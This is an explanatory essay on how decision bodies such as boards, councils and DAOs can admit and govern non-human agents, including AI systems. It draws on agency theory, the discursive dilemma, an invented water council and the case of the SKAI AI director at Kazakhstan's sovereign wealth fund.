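# Governing with non-human agents that hold outsized influence in collective decisions

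## Decision bodies and the non-human agents that take part in them

A decision body is any group with a procedure for reaching one binding decision. Examples include company boards, town councils, shareholder meetings, international assemblies, and online organisations whose members vote on how to spend a common fund. Many participants in these bodies are not individual people. Companies vote at other companies' meetings, states vote in international bodies, and investment funds vote shares bought with their clients' savings. Some bodies now also include AI systems, mostly as advisers and occasionally as voting members.

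A non-human agent is a participant that pursues goals and acts on information without being an individual person. The term covers organisations and AI systems. Applied to AI, it describes what a system does and does not imply that the system has or lacks a mind. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) likewise treats certain AI systems as actors in society because of the decisions they make, and sets aside questions of personhood and consciousness.

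The idea of software that takes part in decisions on someone's behalf came before any software that could do it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) traces the idea through proposals for "e-democracy" in 2005, "deliberationware" in 2007 and "augmented democracy" in 2019, the last of which would give each citizen a digital twin. Working versions now exist. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents, each starting from one person's views, deliberate when that person cannot. The paper also describes the old trade-off behind all representation, that a large group can act only if some people decide for others, who may then doubt that the decision is theirs.

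### The parts of a decision body

A decision body has six parts. The members are those whose votes count. The agenda is the options they vote on, including their order and wording. Advice is the information and arguments members receive before they vote, and the voting rule turns their votes into a decision. Execution is carrying out the decision. Review is checking the results and correcting or removing anyone who handled the decision badly.

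Four of these parts match the steps that the economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, found in every organisation's decisions: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it, and monitoring the result. They grouped initiation with implementation as "decision management", and ratification with monitoring as "decision control". The managers of a large company do not bear most of the gains and losses that their decisions cause, so they may serve their own interests. Fama and Jensen argue that such organisations survive partly because they keep any one person from both managing and controlling the same decision. A small family firm can do without this separation because the people who make the decisions also bear the losses from their mistakes.

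The argument concerns private organisations that compete for customers, so it applies to a public council only by analogy. The analogy is a good one for AI systems, which have no money or career at stake when a decision goes badly. The case for having different parties propose and approve decisions is therefore at least as strong for an AI system as for a salaried manager.

The board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, is a working example. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, the government is the fund's sole shareholder and elects the board's eight members for terms of up to three years. The prime minister chairs the board. The head of the fund's management has a seat but may not chair the board or join its committees, a rule that applies Fama and Jensen's separation. A committee advises on senior appointments and pay. A member with a conflict of interest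 does not vote on the matter, and the minutes record this. The board reviews its own performance every year and brings in an outside consultant at least once every three years. The results affect whether members keep their seats.

### Principals, mandates and persons

In law, agency is a relationship between two persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines it as one in which a person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is risky because the agent gains the power to change the principal's legal position, a feature DeMott and Tan (2025) include in their introduction to the US and English doctrine.

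In law, a natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A company can therefore be an agent or a principal in the full legal sense. An AI system is currently neither kind of person, so it falls outside the legal definition of an agent, and "agent" in "non-human agent" has the looser meaning given above. In practice, according to Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, a bot cannot bear personal responsibility in law, and nobody can vouch that it is fit to sit on a board (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*).

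Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that the human remains the principal while software exercises the delegated authority. They list what anyone dealing with such software needs to know, including which agent is acting, on whose behalf, what the principal authorised, for how long, and whether the principal can revoke that authority.

A mandate is a document that sets out what an agent may decide for its principal, for how long, and how the principal can withdraw that authority. Human agents can often work with less written detail. The American Law Institute ties an agent's actual authority to what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, given what the principal has communicated. It is hard to say what would count as a reasonable belief in a language model, so its mandate has to spell out more.

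### Five routes to influence

A participant can affect outcomes through its own votes, votes it holds for others, advice, control of the agenda, and resources that other members need.

A non-human agent's influence is easiest to see when it has its own vote. The fund Samruk-Kazyna owns the company that operates Kazakhstan's railway infrastructure. According to the draft listing document *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, the fund will keep a majority of the shares after the company's planned offering, and so will control shareholder votes on board appointments. In *First in the Region* (2025), Samruk-Kazyna presented SKAI, a neural network, as a voting member of the fund's own board. The fund's chief executive says that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, Birchall reports, while the country's financial regulator says that the appointment breaches national law. SKAI remains on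 the board as a pilot.

People who own shares through a mutual fund usually leave the voting to the fund's manager. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) objects that this concentrates voting power in a few asset managers who know little about what individual investors want. Some large managers now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of eligible retail investors joined Vanguard's pilot, so offering this choice does little by itself to spread voting power.

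An AI counterpart comes from Arbitrum DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation. A DAO is an online body whose members vote on rules and funds kept on a blockchain, usually with votes weighted by the tokens they hold. Arbitrum DAO delegated 7 million of its ARB tokens to Event Horizon, a project that was to run a pool of votes open to the public. Event Horizon then announced a different model, in which each voter tells an AI "consul" what they broadly want and the consul acts on it. In the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one delegate voted to wind the project down and return the tokens, arguing that AI agents were not part of the original mandate and that the DAO had not ratified the change. Event Horizon described its mandate as increasing the number of people whose voices the DAO hears. Both readings are possible when a mandate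 states a purpose but doesn't specify the means.

Advisers can influence a decision without having a vote. Samruk-Kazyna's Public Council, which brings the views of civil society to the fund, has only a consultative role. Proxy advisers, the firms that tell institutional investors how to vote at company meetings, need not own any shares. The broadest AI example is the United Arab Emirates' National Artificial Intelligence System. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* announced that the system would become an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and all boards of federal entities and government companies from January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes it as holding that position. In the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the cabinet's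 secretary-general says that AI may inform decisions but that authority must stay human.

That assurance covers only who votes, not how much the advice influences the decision. A human who advises one board can mislead only that board, but a bias in a system that advises every federal board could affect all of them at once.

Whoever controls the agenda decides what the members can vote on. In Fama and Jensen's account, the managers of a large company propose and the board ratifies, so a plan that management never puts forward seldom comes to a vote. The nearest case among AI systems is an agent at Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank. Directors and executives there reportedly use it to plan agendas and for analysis before high-level meetings, according to Birchall. The agent's planning falls short of control as long as any director can add an item, but it comes closer if directors stop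 adding them.

Controlling resources gives an agent influence over the members who depend on them. At the end of 2025, the Kazakh railway group owed the fund Samruk-Kazyna 50.7% of its debt in loans and bonds, down from 59.4% two years earlier. Most of the debt to the fund carried below-market interest rates. According to *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, the fund generally does not use its shareholder rights to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It may not need to, because a board that relies on a lender for cheap loans has reason to consider the lender's wishes without being told them.

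This route is less direct for AI systems, which own nothing. But Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point to systems that determine loan approvals and execute trades with little human involvement, and such systems control access to someone else's money. They make this general observation about current AI but do not trace its effect on any particular board or council.

An agent can also have influence by more than one route. Samruk-Kazyna, for example, holds both votes and debt in the railway company. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) warns that AI agents can similarly set the rules of a situation and then act under them. An assistant that drafts a board's agenda and then briefs the directors on each item would be a modest case, and a check of its voting rights alone would miss this influence.

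### Quotas, coalitions and pivotal members

The quota is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can pass a proposal by themselves, and it is minimal if losing any one of them would make it no longer decisive. A member is pivotal if changing that member's vote would change the outcome.

In a committee of three people with one vote each and a quota of two, any two members form a minimal decisive coalition. All three together are also decisive, but not minimal, because the proposal still passes if one leaves. If the members are Ana, Ben and Carla, Carla is pivotal when Ana votes yes and Ben votes no, but not when both vote yes, although she has one vote in both cases. A member's influence on the outcome is therefore different from the number of votes they hold. Power indices are formulas that calculate influence from votes by counting how often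 a member is pivotal.

### Why "outsized" needs a baseline

Influence is outsized only relative to some standard, and people who disagree about an agent's influence are often using different standards. Suppose a shareholder owns three quarters of a company and casts three quarters of the votes. Its voting share is proportionate to the capital it has put in, but far larger than it would be if each shareholder had one vote. A town's influence on a regional council could instead be compared with its population.

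The baseline from here on is an equal member's share, which is one divided by the number of members. Outsized influence is influence on outcomes well above that share, whatever its source. Samruk-Kazyna's board has eight members, so an equal share is one eighth, and SKAI's single vote gives it exactly that. Any outsized influence SKAI has must come from something other than its vote.

Anyone can work out this baseline from the list of members, without arguing over whose stake is larger. However, in a company with a hundred thousand shareholders, an equal share is so small that every pension fund exceeds it, and a participant that can split itself into several members can shift the baseline in its own favour. Exceeding the baseline does not prove that anything is wrong, because those who carry more of the risk or speak for more people may have a good claim to more influence. When influence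 is outsized, someone has to make that claim and defend it.

### A water council

The following steps use one invented example. A water council has five members: a company with 4 votes, a town with 2, and three users' associations with 1 each. A proposal needs 5 of the 9 votes to pass. All five members are organisations, so no natural person holds a vote in their own right. An equal share for each member would be one fifth.

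### The steps, and when each is done

Anyone who designs or assesses a decision body that includes a non-human agent has to settle nine questions. The order matters, because nobody can measure an agent's influence before fixing its role, or write a mandate without knowing who the principal is. Some steps require repeating earlier ones. For instance, a new ceiling on votes changes every member's influence, so the designer has to measure it again.

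| Step | It is done when |
|---|---|
| Identify the agent | A written record names the organisation or AI system, its principal, and whoever can instruct or alter it. |
| Choose its role | The body's rules give it one role (tool, adviser, proxy or voting member), and the law permits that role. |
| Measure its influence | The designer has an estimate of how far it can change outcomes, and has compared it with an equal member's share. |
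| Delegate votes to it | Every principal whose votes it casts has a mandate with a scope, an end date and a way to withdraw. |
| Count it | A rule settles when several agents count as one member, and someone has the means to check. |
| Cap it | The rules fix vote weights, any ceiling and the quota, and the designer has repeated the measurement under them. |
| Limit its informal influence | Advice, agenda control and resources each have a stated limit, such as every member's right to add an agenda item. |
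| Keep it answerable and removable | A named natural or legal person answers for what it does, and the body can remove it without its consent. |
| Test the result | The body has tried the arrangement on practice decisions, and has set a review date and the findings that would end it. |

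## Deciding whether something is an agent, and on whose behalf it acts

The company on the water council and the spreadsheet that calculates each member's water allocation can both change what the council decides, but only the company is an agent. A designer who missed this would either write mandates for the spreadsheet or treat the company as a tool of its staff. An AI system could be an agent or not, so the designer first has to know what makes something an agent.

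### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an account of agency that applies to people, organisations and machines. In the version in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021), an agent has representational states, which serve as its beliefs about the world, and motivational states, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals, guided by those beliefs. None of this requires consciousness. The water company's adopted forecast of river flow is a representational state, its business plan is a motivational state, and its votes on the council are actions.

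An organisation that meets the conditions through its own procedures is a group agent. Its members may disagree strongly about its direction, as long as the organisation as a whole behaves like something with goals. Pedestrians sharing a street do not form a group agent, and neither do workers on strike. The strikers cooperate and may share an intention, but each of them acts as an individual.

The conditions for agency are easy to meet. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, accepts that even a thermostat can qualify, since it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on or off to reach it. A designer therefore learns very little from knowing that an AI system meets the conditions. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a more detailed account, describing agency as a profile of seven capacities that each come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness,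 forming expectations about the value of possible actions, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has these capacities only to a low degree. On a council, planning probably matters most, because a system that concedes a small point in March to win support in June needs rules that a system making a one-off calculation does not.

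Nobody can directly inspect a company's beliefs, and inspecting a neural network's is hardly easier. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, and seeing whether this predicts its behaviour well. People, many animals and well-organised firms pass this test, but a volcano fails because physics predicts its behaviour better. Dennett holds that passing the test is all there is to being an agent, whereas List counts it as good evidence that the underlying states exist. This difference matters when a system looks purposeful on every proposal anyone has tried, because on List's view it could still have no stable goal behind its answers.

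Some philosophers, such as Anthony Quinton, think that attributing a belief to a group is only an indirect way of attributing it to the members. List replies that explanations of firms in economics, and of states in international relations, depend on treating them as agents. Scientists usually accept that a property is real, at least provisionally, when their best explanations need it. But a sceptic can deny that these explanations need group agents, and say that "the firm wants profit" is a convenient abbreviation for a long story about managers. A better answer to Quinton would be a case in which a claim about a group's beliefs cannot be translated into claims about its members.

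### When a group's view differs from its members'

The discursive dilemma is such a case. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a contract and the defendant breached it.

| | There was a contract | The defendant breached it | The defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
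| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the court would contradict itself if it adopted the majority's answer to every question. It would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable, which contradicts the law it is applying. A court cannot act on contradictory findings, so it cannot simply adopt the majority's answer to each question.

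Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability. The defendant wins by two votes to one, which is the outcome most of the judges believe is right. But the court has no shared reason for its verdict. Most of the judges think there was a contract, and most think the defendant breached it, so a lawyer reading the decision could not tell why the defendant was not liable.

Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the two premises and derive the verdict from the results. The defendant now loses. The court has coherent reasons that it can apply to the next case, but two of its three judges think the verdict is wrong. List gives a starker example with three premises. Each judge rejects a different one, so all three believe the defendant is not liable, but the court still finds the defendant liable under the premise-based procedure. The court then holds a view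 that none of its members holds, so Quinton's translation fails.

The group's view depends on its members' views, so the verdict stays the same if no judge changes any answer. But the verdict depends on the pattern of their answers across all the questions, so asking the judges about liability alone is not enough to determine it. Formal results that List cites extend the point beyond courts. A group that wants consistent views on connected questions generally cannot settle each question by looking only at what its members think about that question.

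The conclusion-based procedure avoids the problem in a single case, but the problem can return over time. A council might vote in January to build a reservoir, in March to freeze water charges and in May to take on no debt, with a different majority each time. Eventually it has to let an earlier decision constrain a later one, even if the current majority objects. Its decisions then depend on its record as well as on its members' current opinions.

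The same structure can appear on the water council. Suppose its rules require a cut in water use whenever the river is low and a cut would restore it. The company, with 4 votes, thinks the river is low but doubts that a cut would help. The town, with 2, accepts both claims. The three users' associations, with 1 vote each, deny that the river is low but agree that a cut would help if it were. "The river is low" gets 6 votes and "a cut would help" gets 5, so both reach the quota of 5. "Make the cut" gets only the town's 2. Whoever chooses which questions go to a vote therefore decides whether the cut happens, without any member changing its mind.

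### The parallel between organisations and AI systems

List argues that organisations and AI systems belong in the same category because both are distinct from individual humans, pursue goals with some autonomy, and can make a real difference to society. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. He limits the comparison to AI systems that make consequential decisions fairly independently, and regards weaker systems as advanced tools.

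If the parallel holds, both kinds of agent raise the same regulatory questions. Can the agent itself answer for harm, or must a human always do so? Which decisions may it make alone? Should the law let it own property or sign contracts? Legal systems have already answered these questions for companies, and List uses the answers as a template. For example, he would have regulators permit an AI system where the stakes are high only if someone is fit to answer for it.

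List argues that an AI system's actions can be its own even though people design, own and run it, just as an adult's actions are the adult's own even though parents do much to make their children who they are. He concedes that human beings make up an organisation, whereas they only cause an AI system to exist and to work as it does. He takes this to make AI systems potentially more independent, because a system in operation may need no further human input. That inference is sound for a system that its makers leave alone, but much weaker for one whose operator rewrites the instructions every week.

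### Two objections to the parallel

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, start from the same difference but reach the opposite conclusion. They wrote before List, in response to earlier scholars who had defended the responsibility of robots by pointing to companies. They argue that nearly every reason for or against blaming a company depends on the people inside it. A fine hurts someone and gives shareholders a motive to put checks on the board. Punishing an AI system deters none of its parts, because they are not agents.

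Their main example is a system that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist programmer built it. The system will carry on as before even if the programmer stops being racist, whereas a racist organisation will change if every member stops being racist, because they will start removing its racist policies.

Both halves of the example overstate the contrast. The discursive dilemma shows that a group's procedure can produce results that all its members reject, so when members change their minds, the group's conduct changes only if they also change the procedure. And most organisations that deploy an AI system can retrain it or withdraw it. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that criticism of a system may move its maker to redesign it, though they deny that this amounts to holding the system responsible. A decision body can accept that denial, because it needs someone who responds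 to pressure, and for an AI system that is someone other than the system itself.

Someone could also accept this objection and still agree with List that companies and AI systems are both agents. The two philosophers grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have beliefs and intentions, and they describe an AI agent as a device that perceives its surroundings and makes its own decisions. They object to applying the theory of corporate blame to AI.

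A more radical objection is that agency is not a property a model has. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that people confer agency on one another, and on things, by treating them as answerable for what they do. They compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six mention control over behaviour, but only one, from a researcher on systems of several interacting agents, includes accountability, in the form of an obligation to others. They would ask a user who calls a chatbot an agent whether the user would blame it for a failure, accept its explanation as a real answer, or expect it to return a gift.

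This account fits the dispute over SKAI, the AI system on the board of the Kazakh fund Samruk-Kazyna. The fund and the regulator disagree about the software's status, and inspecting the network would not settle the disagreement. However, an assistant that drafts a council's agenda influences the council's decisions even if everyone calls it a word processor. A designer therefore has to ask both how a system behaves, which is List's question, and what standing the body has given it.

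Timaite and Castelle also warn of "agency washing", in which a company presents its product as an agent so that people blame the product for its actions. The warning applies most to capable systems, because claims that they are independent are more believable. This is a good reason for the body to name the operator in its records even when a system meets all three of List's conditions.

### Which precedents survive the differences

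Decision-making bodies' existing rules for companies, funds and states are based on certain features of organisations. AI systems lack some of these features and have others that no organisation has.

An organisation needs people to carry out its decisions, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Rules that require two signatures or protect whistleblowers rely on this. An AI system has no members who could do the same. It may decline some instructions, but only because of how it was trained, and whoever controls the training can change that. Such rules therefore work for an AI system only if the body using it appoints people who can stop its vote. List also supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which would let investigators reconstruct how a system reached a decision. This could reveal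 what a leak might have revealed, but it can't replace people who are able to refuse to carry out a decision.

Fines work on organisations because organisations have assets, and a regulator can also suspend their licences. An AI system owns nothing, and Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholarship that calls it "inherently insolvent". Fining it like an organisation therefore works only if someone else provides the money. List suggests backing the system with assets, financial guarantees or insurance. A council could require a deposit from the operator before letting the system vote.

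An AI system's speed is less of a problem in a council than in a driverless car, which, as Chai and Railton point out, must make split-second choices with no time to consult a human. Hardly any council has to vote that fast, and notice periods and fixed meeting dates still work because they bind every member to the same calendar. But they no longer limit the number of proposals. A company needs staff time to write amendments, whereas an AI system could file two hundred on the last permitted evening, so a body that relies on deadlines should also limit how many proposals each member may submit.

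Copying an AI system disrupts "one member, one vote" more than setting up a subsidiary does. Each subsidiary a company sets up needs registration, officers and accounts, and those costs have helped keep the rule workable. An operator can start another copy of an AI system in moments. The body then cannot apply the rule until it can tell one system from another, which is a separate step. Copies can also share a mistake, so the same opinion from five copies may be worth no more than one.

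The most serious difference between an AI system and a company is that someone outside the system can edit its goals. A company can change its purpose too, but usually through a board or shareholder decision that takes time and leaves a record. Chai and Railton observe that the people operating today's AI agents still mostly set the end goals, while the systems choose sub-goals and plans. An operator could rewrite those end goals between two meetings while the system keeps its name and seat. This undermines fixed-term appointments, which assume that the member voting in the third year is the one the body appointed in the first. A body can fix this by treating any significant change to a system's instructions or model as a new appointment that needs approval. Editable goals also make a badly instructed system far easier to correct than a company's culture.

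Organisations also last, so a company that breaks a promise to the council will meet the same members next year, and its reputation gives it a reason to behave. An AI system's supplier may replace the model at any time. According to Timaite and Castelle, the models of 2025 could not keep learning after deployment, so blaming one for a failure was of little use. An operator can attach a file of past promises and decisions, but whoever keeps the file can alter it. Rules that depend on reputation and repeated dealings therefore carry over to the operator, and only if the seat is held in the operator's name.

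### A representative, or a participant with aims of its own

Lawyers and economists usually start with the relationship between a principal and the agent who acts for it, rather than with whether something is an agent at all. Timaite and Castelle distinguish this principal-agent view from their own because it presumes that somebody has delegated something. On the principal-agent view, the agent is a representative. When it votes, the body counts the vote as the principal's and applies the principal's conflicts of interest to it, regardless of what the agent would prefer.

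On List and Pettit's view, an agent has aims that do not reduce to anyone else's. A decision-making body that includes such an agent has one more set of interests to consider, and should ask what the agent's aims are even when the party it acts for is satisfied.

Real agents often act on someone else's behalf while also having aims of their own. A fund manager votes on behalf of savers and also wants to keep earning fees. Economists assume this in their version of the principal-agent view, and it is why Fama and Jensen wanted to separate proposing decisions from approving them. A representative with no aims of its own would need monitoring only for mistakes.

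AI systems involve more parties. Event Horizon, the voting project in Arbitrum DAO, planned to give each voter an AI "consul". The voter is the principal, but the project runs the consul, and another firm may have trained the underlying model. A consul could vote in a way that suits any of the three. It could also have tendencies that none of them chose, such as favouring compromises or the first option on the ballot. A decision body can treat such a tendency as the system's own aim if it is stable and persists when the operator instructs the system otherwise. This definition leaves open whether the system wants anything in the sense that a person does.

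### Three questions to ask of any candidate

Suppose the water company offers the council an AI system as a sixth member with one vote. According to the company, the system's only aim is to keep the river above a safe minimum flow, and it will act for the river rather than for any member. The council can check this claim by asking three questions.

The first question to ask is who can change the system's goals. The answer should include everyone who can rewrite its instructions, retrain or replace its model, or choose the data it reads. It should also cover who can change its sub-goals, because "protect the river" and "protect the river at the lowest cost to users" can produce different votes. For an organisation, the list includes those who appoint its board and any lender it depends on. In this case, the company's engineers can change everything without telling the council.

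The council can next check who gains from the system's votes by going through its recommendations on past proposals and noting which member each one would have helped. A gain does not prove control, since the town may profit from votes that the users' associations cast for their own reasons, but it can help the council decide which member to investigate. Here, most of the recommendations would have let the company take more water.

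Finally, the council should ask whether the system's stated aim or its operator's interest better predicts what it does. This is Dennett's test with two rival predictions. The council gives 40 old proposals to two people who have not seen the system's answers. One predicts each vote from the aim of protecting the river, the other from the company's commercial interest. They make the same prediction on 28 proposals, so only the other 12 can help the council decide between the two explanations. On those 12, the system votes as the company's interest predicts 10 times. If each prediction were equally likely to be right on each proposal, the company's interest would correctly predict 10 or more of the 12 votes about 2% of the time (79 chances in 4,096). This holds only if the 12 proposals are unrelated. If several of them concern the same pumping station, the evidence is weaker.

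The answers may conflict. Even if the system had followed the river's interest in all 12 cases, the company could still have changed its instructions the next day. The question about control should therefore carry the most weight, because a system that one member can alter alone and in secret is that member's representative, however well it has behaved so far. The council should treat the proposed sixth vote as a fifth vote for the company. If the council admitted the system and left the quota at 5, the company could pass any proposal without any other member's support.

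## Choosing its role: tool, adviser, proxy or voting member

The company that offered the water council an AI system as a sixth member also controls that system, which is reason enough to refuse it a vote. The council might still want the system's forecasts of river flow, and voting member is only one of several roles it could give the system.

A designer can choose among four roles. A tool works for one member or for the staff and has no part in the body's procedure. An adviser addresses the whole body but does not vote. A proxy casts someone else's votes. A voting member has its own vote. The roles also differ in whether the agent counts toward the quorum, the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid.

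| | Tool | Adviser | Proxy | Voting member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Whatever its user shows it | Those the body sends it | Those due to its principal | All |
| Speech | None in its own name | By invitation or as of right | On its principal's behalf | As of right |
| Proposals | None | None, though it may recommend | On its principal's behalf, if the rules allow | As of right |
| Vote | None | None | Its principal's | Its own |
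| Place in the quorum | No | No | Usually, in its principal's place | Yes |

Bodies vary these roles. An observer is an adviser who hears the discussion but usually speaks only when invited. A body that lets its adviser file proposals also gives it some control over the agenda. Some bodies cannot offer every role. Shareholders can generally send a proxy to a company meeting, but Kazakhstan's companies act forbids directors to delegate their functions, as Yersain Ospanov notes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), an analysis for the Central Asian law firm Unicase. A proxy therefore does not seem possible on a Kazakh board.

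### Arguments for formal standing

A powerful organisation influences decisions whether or not it has a seat. If the water company can lobby the town in private or threaten to close a pumping station, it may get its way without voting. A seat brings some of this influence under rules, because the company then has to argue in front of the other members, declare its conflicts of interest and have its votes minuted. But the company could take the seat and carry on lobbying, so this is a good reason to offer one only if the terms also restrict what the company does outside the meetings.

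The body also gains information, since the company probably knows more about the reservoir than the other four members put together. But an adviser can supply the same figures, so this knowledge is a good reason to consult the company and a weak one for giving it a vote.

A better argument for a vote is that some participants could otherwise leave. If the company can ignore the council's decisions or delay them in court for years, the council may get more cooperation by letting it vote, and sometimes lose, than by excluding it. This argument applies to companies and states because they can leave. An AI system cannot leave on its own, although its operator can withdraw it, so the argument supports at most a seat for the operator.

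### Arguments for exclusion

A parliament or town council gets its authority from people who each count once. If a company also has a seat, its owners are represented twice, once as citizens and once through the company. A few places accept this, such as the City of London, which lets businesses appoint voters in its local elections. The objection to double representation is much weaker on the water council, where every member is an organisation and no individual has an equal vote to protect. But the council would face a similar objection if it admitted the company's AI system, because the company would then be represented twice.

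Another objection is that nobody can punish the agent. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator raised a version of this objection in a reply to a shareholders' association. The regulator said an independent director needs professional judgement and must bear personal and fiduciary responsibility, meaning a duty to put the company's interests first. Organisations can meet much of this objection, but an AI system owns nothing, so somebody else has to answer for it, and legal personhood alone would not change that.

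Another risk is borrowed legitimacy. A seat beside ministers or directors gives an AI system status, and its presence makes them look more neutral, even if the same people still make the decisions in the same way. Organisations can be used like this too, as when a company invites a charity onto a panel whose advice it always ignores. AI systems are especially suited to this use because many people assume that a computer has no interests of its own.

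Most of these arguments are compatible with letting a non-human agent give advice. They count much more strongly against giving it a vote, particularly if it cannot leave, pay or be shamed.

### Human delegates at the ILO

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, has given employers and workers their own voting delegates since 1919. Under its constitution, each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, if it has any. Each delegate votes individually, so a workers' delegate can vote against the government that nominated them.

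The ILO's rules also separate speech from voting. Delegates may bring advisers, who cannot vote in their own right and may speak only if their delegate asks and the conference's president agrees. If a government nominates an employers' delegate but no workers' delegate, the employers' delegate may attend and speak but not vote, so a government cannot give employers a voting advantage by leaving the workers' seat empty. The conference can also vote, by a two-thirds majority, to refuse a delegate whose nomination broke the rules.

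A decision body could copy much of this for an AI system by having a named human cast any vote the system advises on. That person could question or reject the advice, but if they only read out the system's answer, the arrangement adds little beyond a signature. The ILO's nomination rule is harder to copy. A trade union's claim to represent its members has some meaning because they can replace its leaders. Nobody elects a language model, so the ILO precedent fits only a system that represents identifiable people who can dismiss it.

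### Human guardians for a river

New Zealand has a precedent for representing an entity that cannot speak. A 2017 Act recognises the Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea, as a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. Two people jointly hold an office, Te Pou Tupua, that acts and speaks for the river. The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and the Crown (the government) nominates the other. They exercise the river's rights and take responsibility for its liabilities in its name.

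The Act gives the river a public voice that no single party appoints, though legal personhood does not by itself give it a vote on any council. The water company's system has no such independence, since the company's own engineers control its instructions. A council that wanted a voice for its river could instead appoint two guardians, have the company nominate only one, and let both use the system.

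The guardians would have to work out what the river needs, and they might disagree. That is an advantage, because two people who have to agree on what to tell the council will examine a forecast more closely than a company that wants a particular answer from it.

### Why directors usually have to be natural persons

Company law has long dealt with a similar question, because companies have often wanted to sit on other companies' boards. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires every director to be a natural person. A court can disqualify or imprison a human director, and a human, unlike a company, cannot be dissolved to escape a debt. The rule also makes it harder to hide who is in charge behind a chain of companies that direct one another.

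Other jurisdictions let companies serve as directors, with conditions. The United Kingdom requires at least one natural person on each board, which leaves other seats open to companies. Parliament legislated in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but ministers had not brought the ban into force a decade later. In France, a company can be a director of a société anonyme, the usual form for large firms, if it names a permanent representative. The representative has the same duties and liabilities as a director sitting in their own name, and the company is liable too. Kazakhstan has both approaches. Its domestic law allows only natural persons as directors, but according to Ospanov, the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone with separate commercial rules, recognises corporate directors.

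None of these exceptions would admit an AI system, because they cover only legal persons. The French arrangement does suggest a lawful way to get a similar result. A company that serves as a director could consult an AI system before its human representative votes. The system would be a tool, and the company and its representative would both answer for the vote.

### SKAI, a director with an announced vote

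SKAI joined the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund on 26 September 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna. The fund had given it access to board decisions going back to 2008. It would be able to vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, reported Marabai, in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

The fund has been inconsistent about what kind of member SKAI is. It announced a "digital independent member" and, as Ospanov notes, told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. Its 2025 report counts four independent directors, and SKAI is not one of them. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, the 2026 draft listing document, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

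Independent directors are meant to check the management and the dominant shareholder, and SKAI is badly placed to check either. Its underlying language model belongs to Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), and runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's portfolio companies. The people best able to change SKAI's answers work for the fund's management or for the government, which is the fund's only shareholder.

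The fund also uses the name SKAI for a wider set of AI tools. In Profit.kz's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-шешімдерді өндірістік процестерге белсенді енгізуде*, the chief executive at the time describes assistants for procurement, finance, investment and four other areas, which the fund plans to merge into one. He expected AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years. If the board member shares models or data with these assistants, the same system could help managers prepare a proposal and then vote to approve it, which Fama and Jensen's separation of proposing from approving is meant to prevent.

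#### Whether the seat is lawful

Kazakhstan's companies act allows only natural persons to be directors. Ospanov reports that the fund defends the appointment by citing a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov replies that this provision doesn't address who is eligible, and that the companies act applies where the special law has no rule. The financial regulator also regards the natural-person rule as mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it. TASS reports that the shareholders' association has asked the prosecutor general for a legal assessment.

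Even if SKAI's appointment stands, the board's procedures do not suit a member that cannot sign a ballot. The board can decide by absentee ballot, but the decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to form a quorum. If an employee signs SKAI's ballot, a court might treat that as delegation, which the act forbids. If nobody signs, it is unclear whether SKAI should count towards the quorum.

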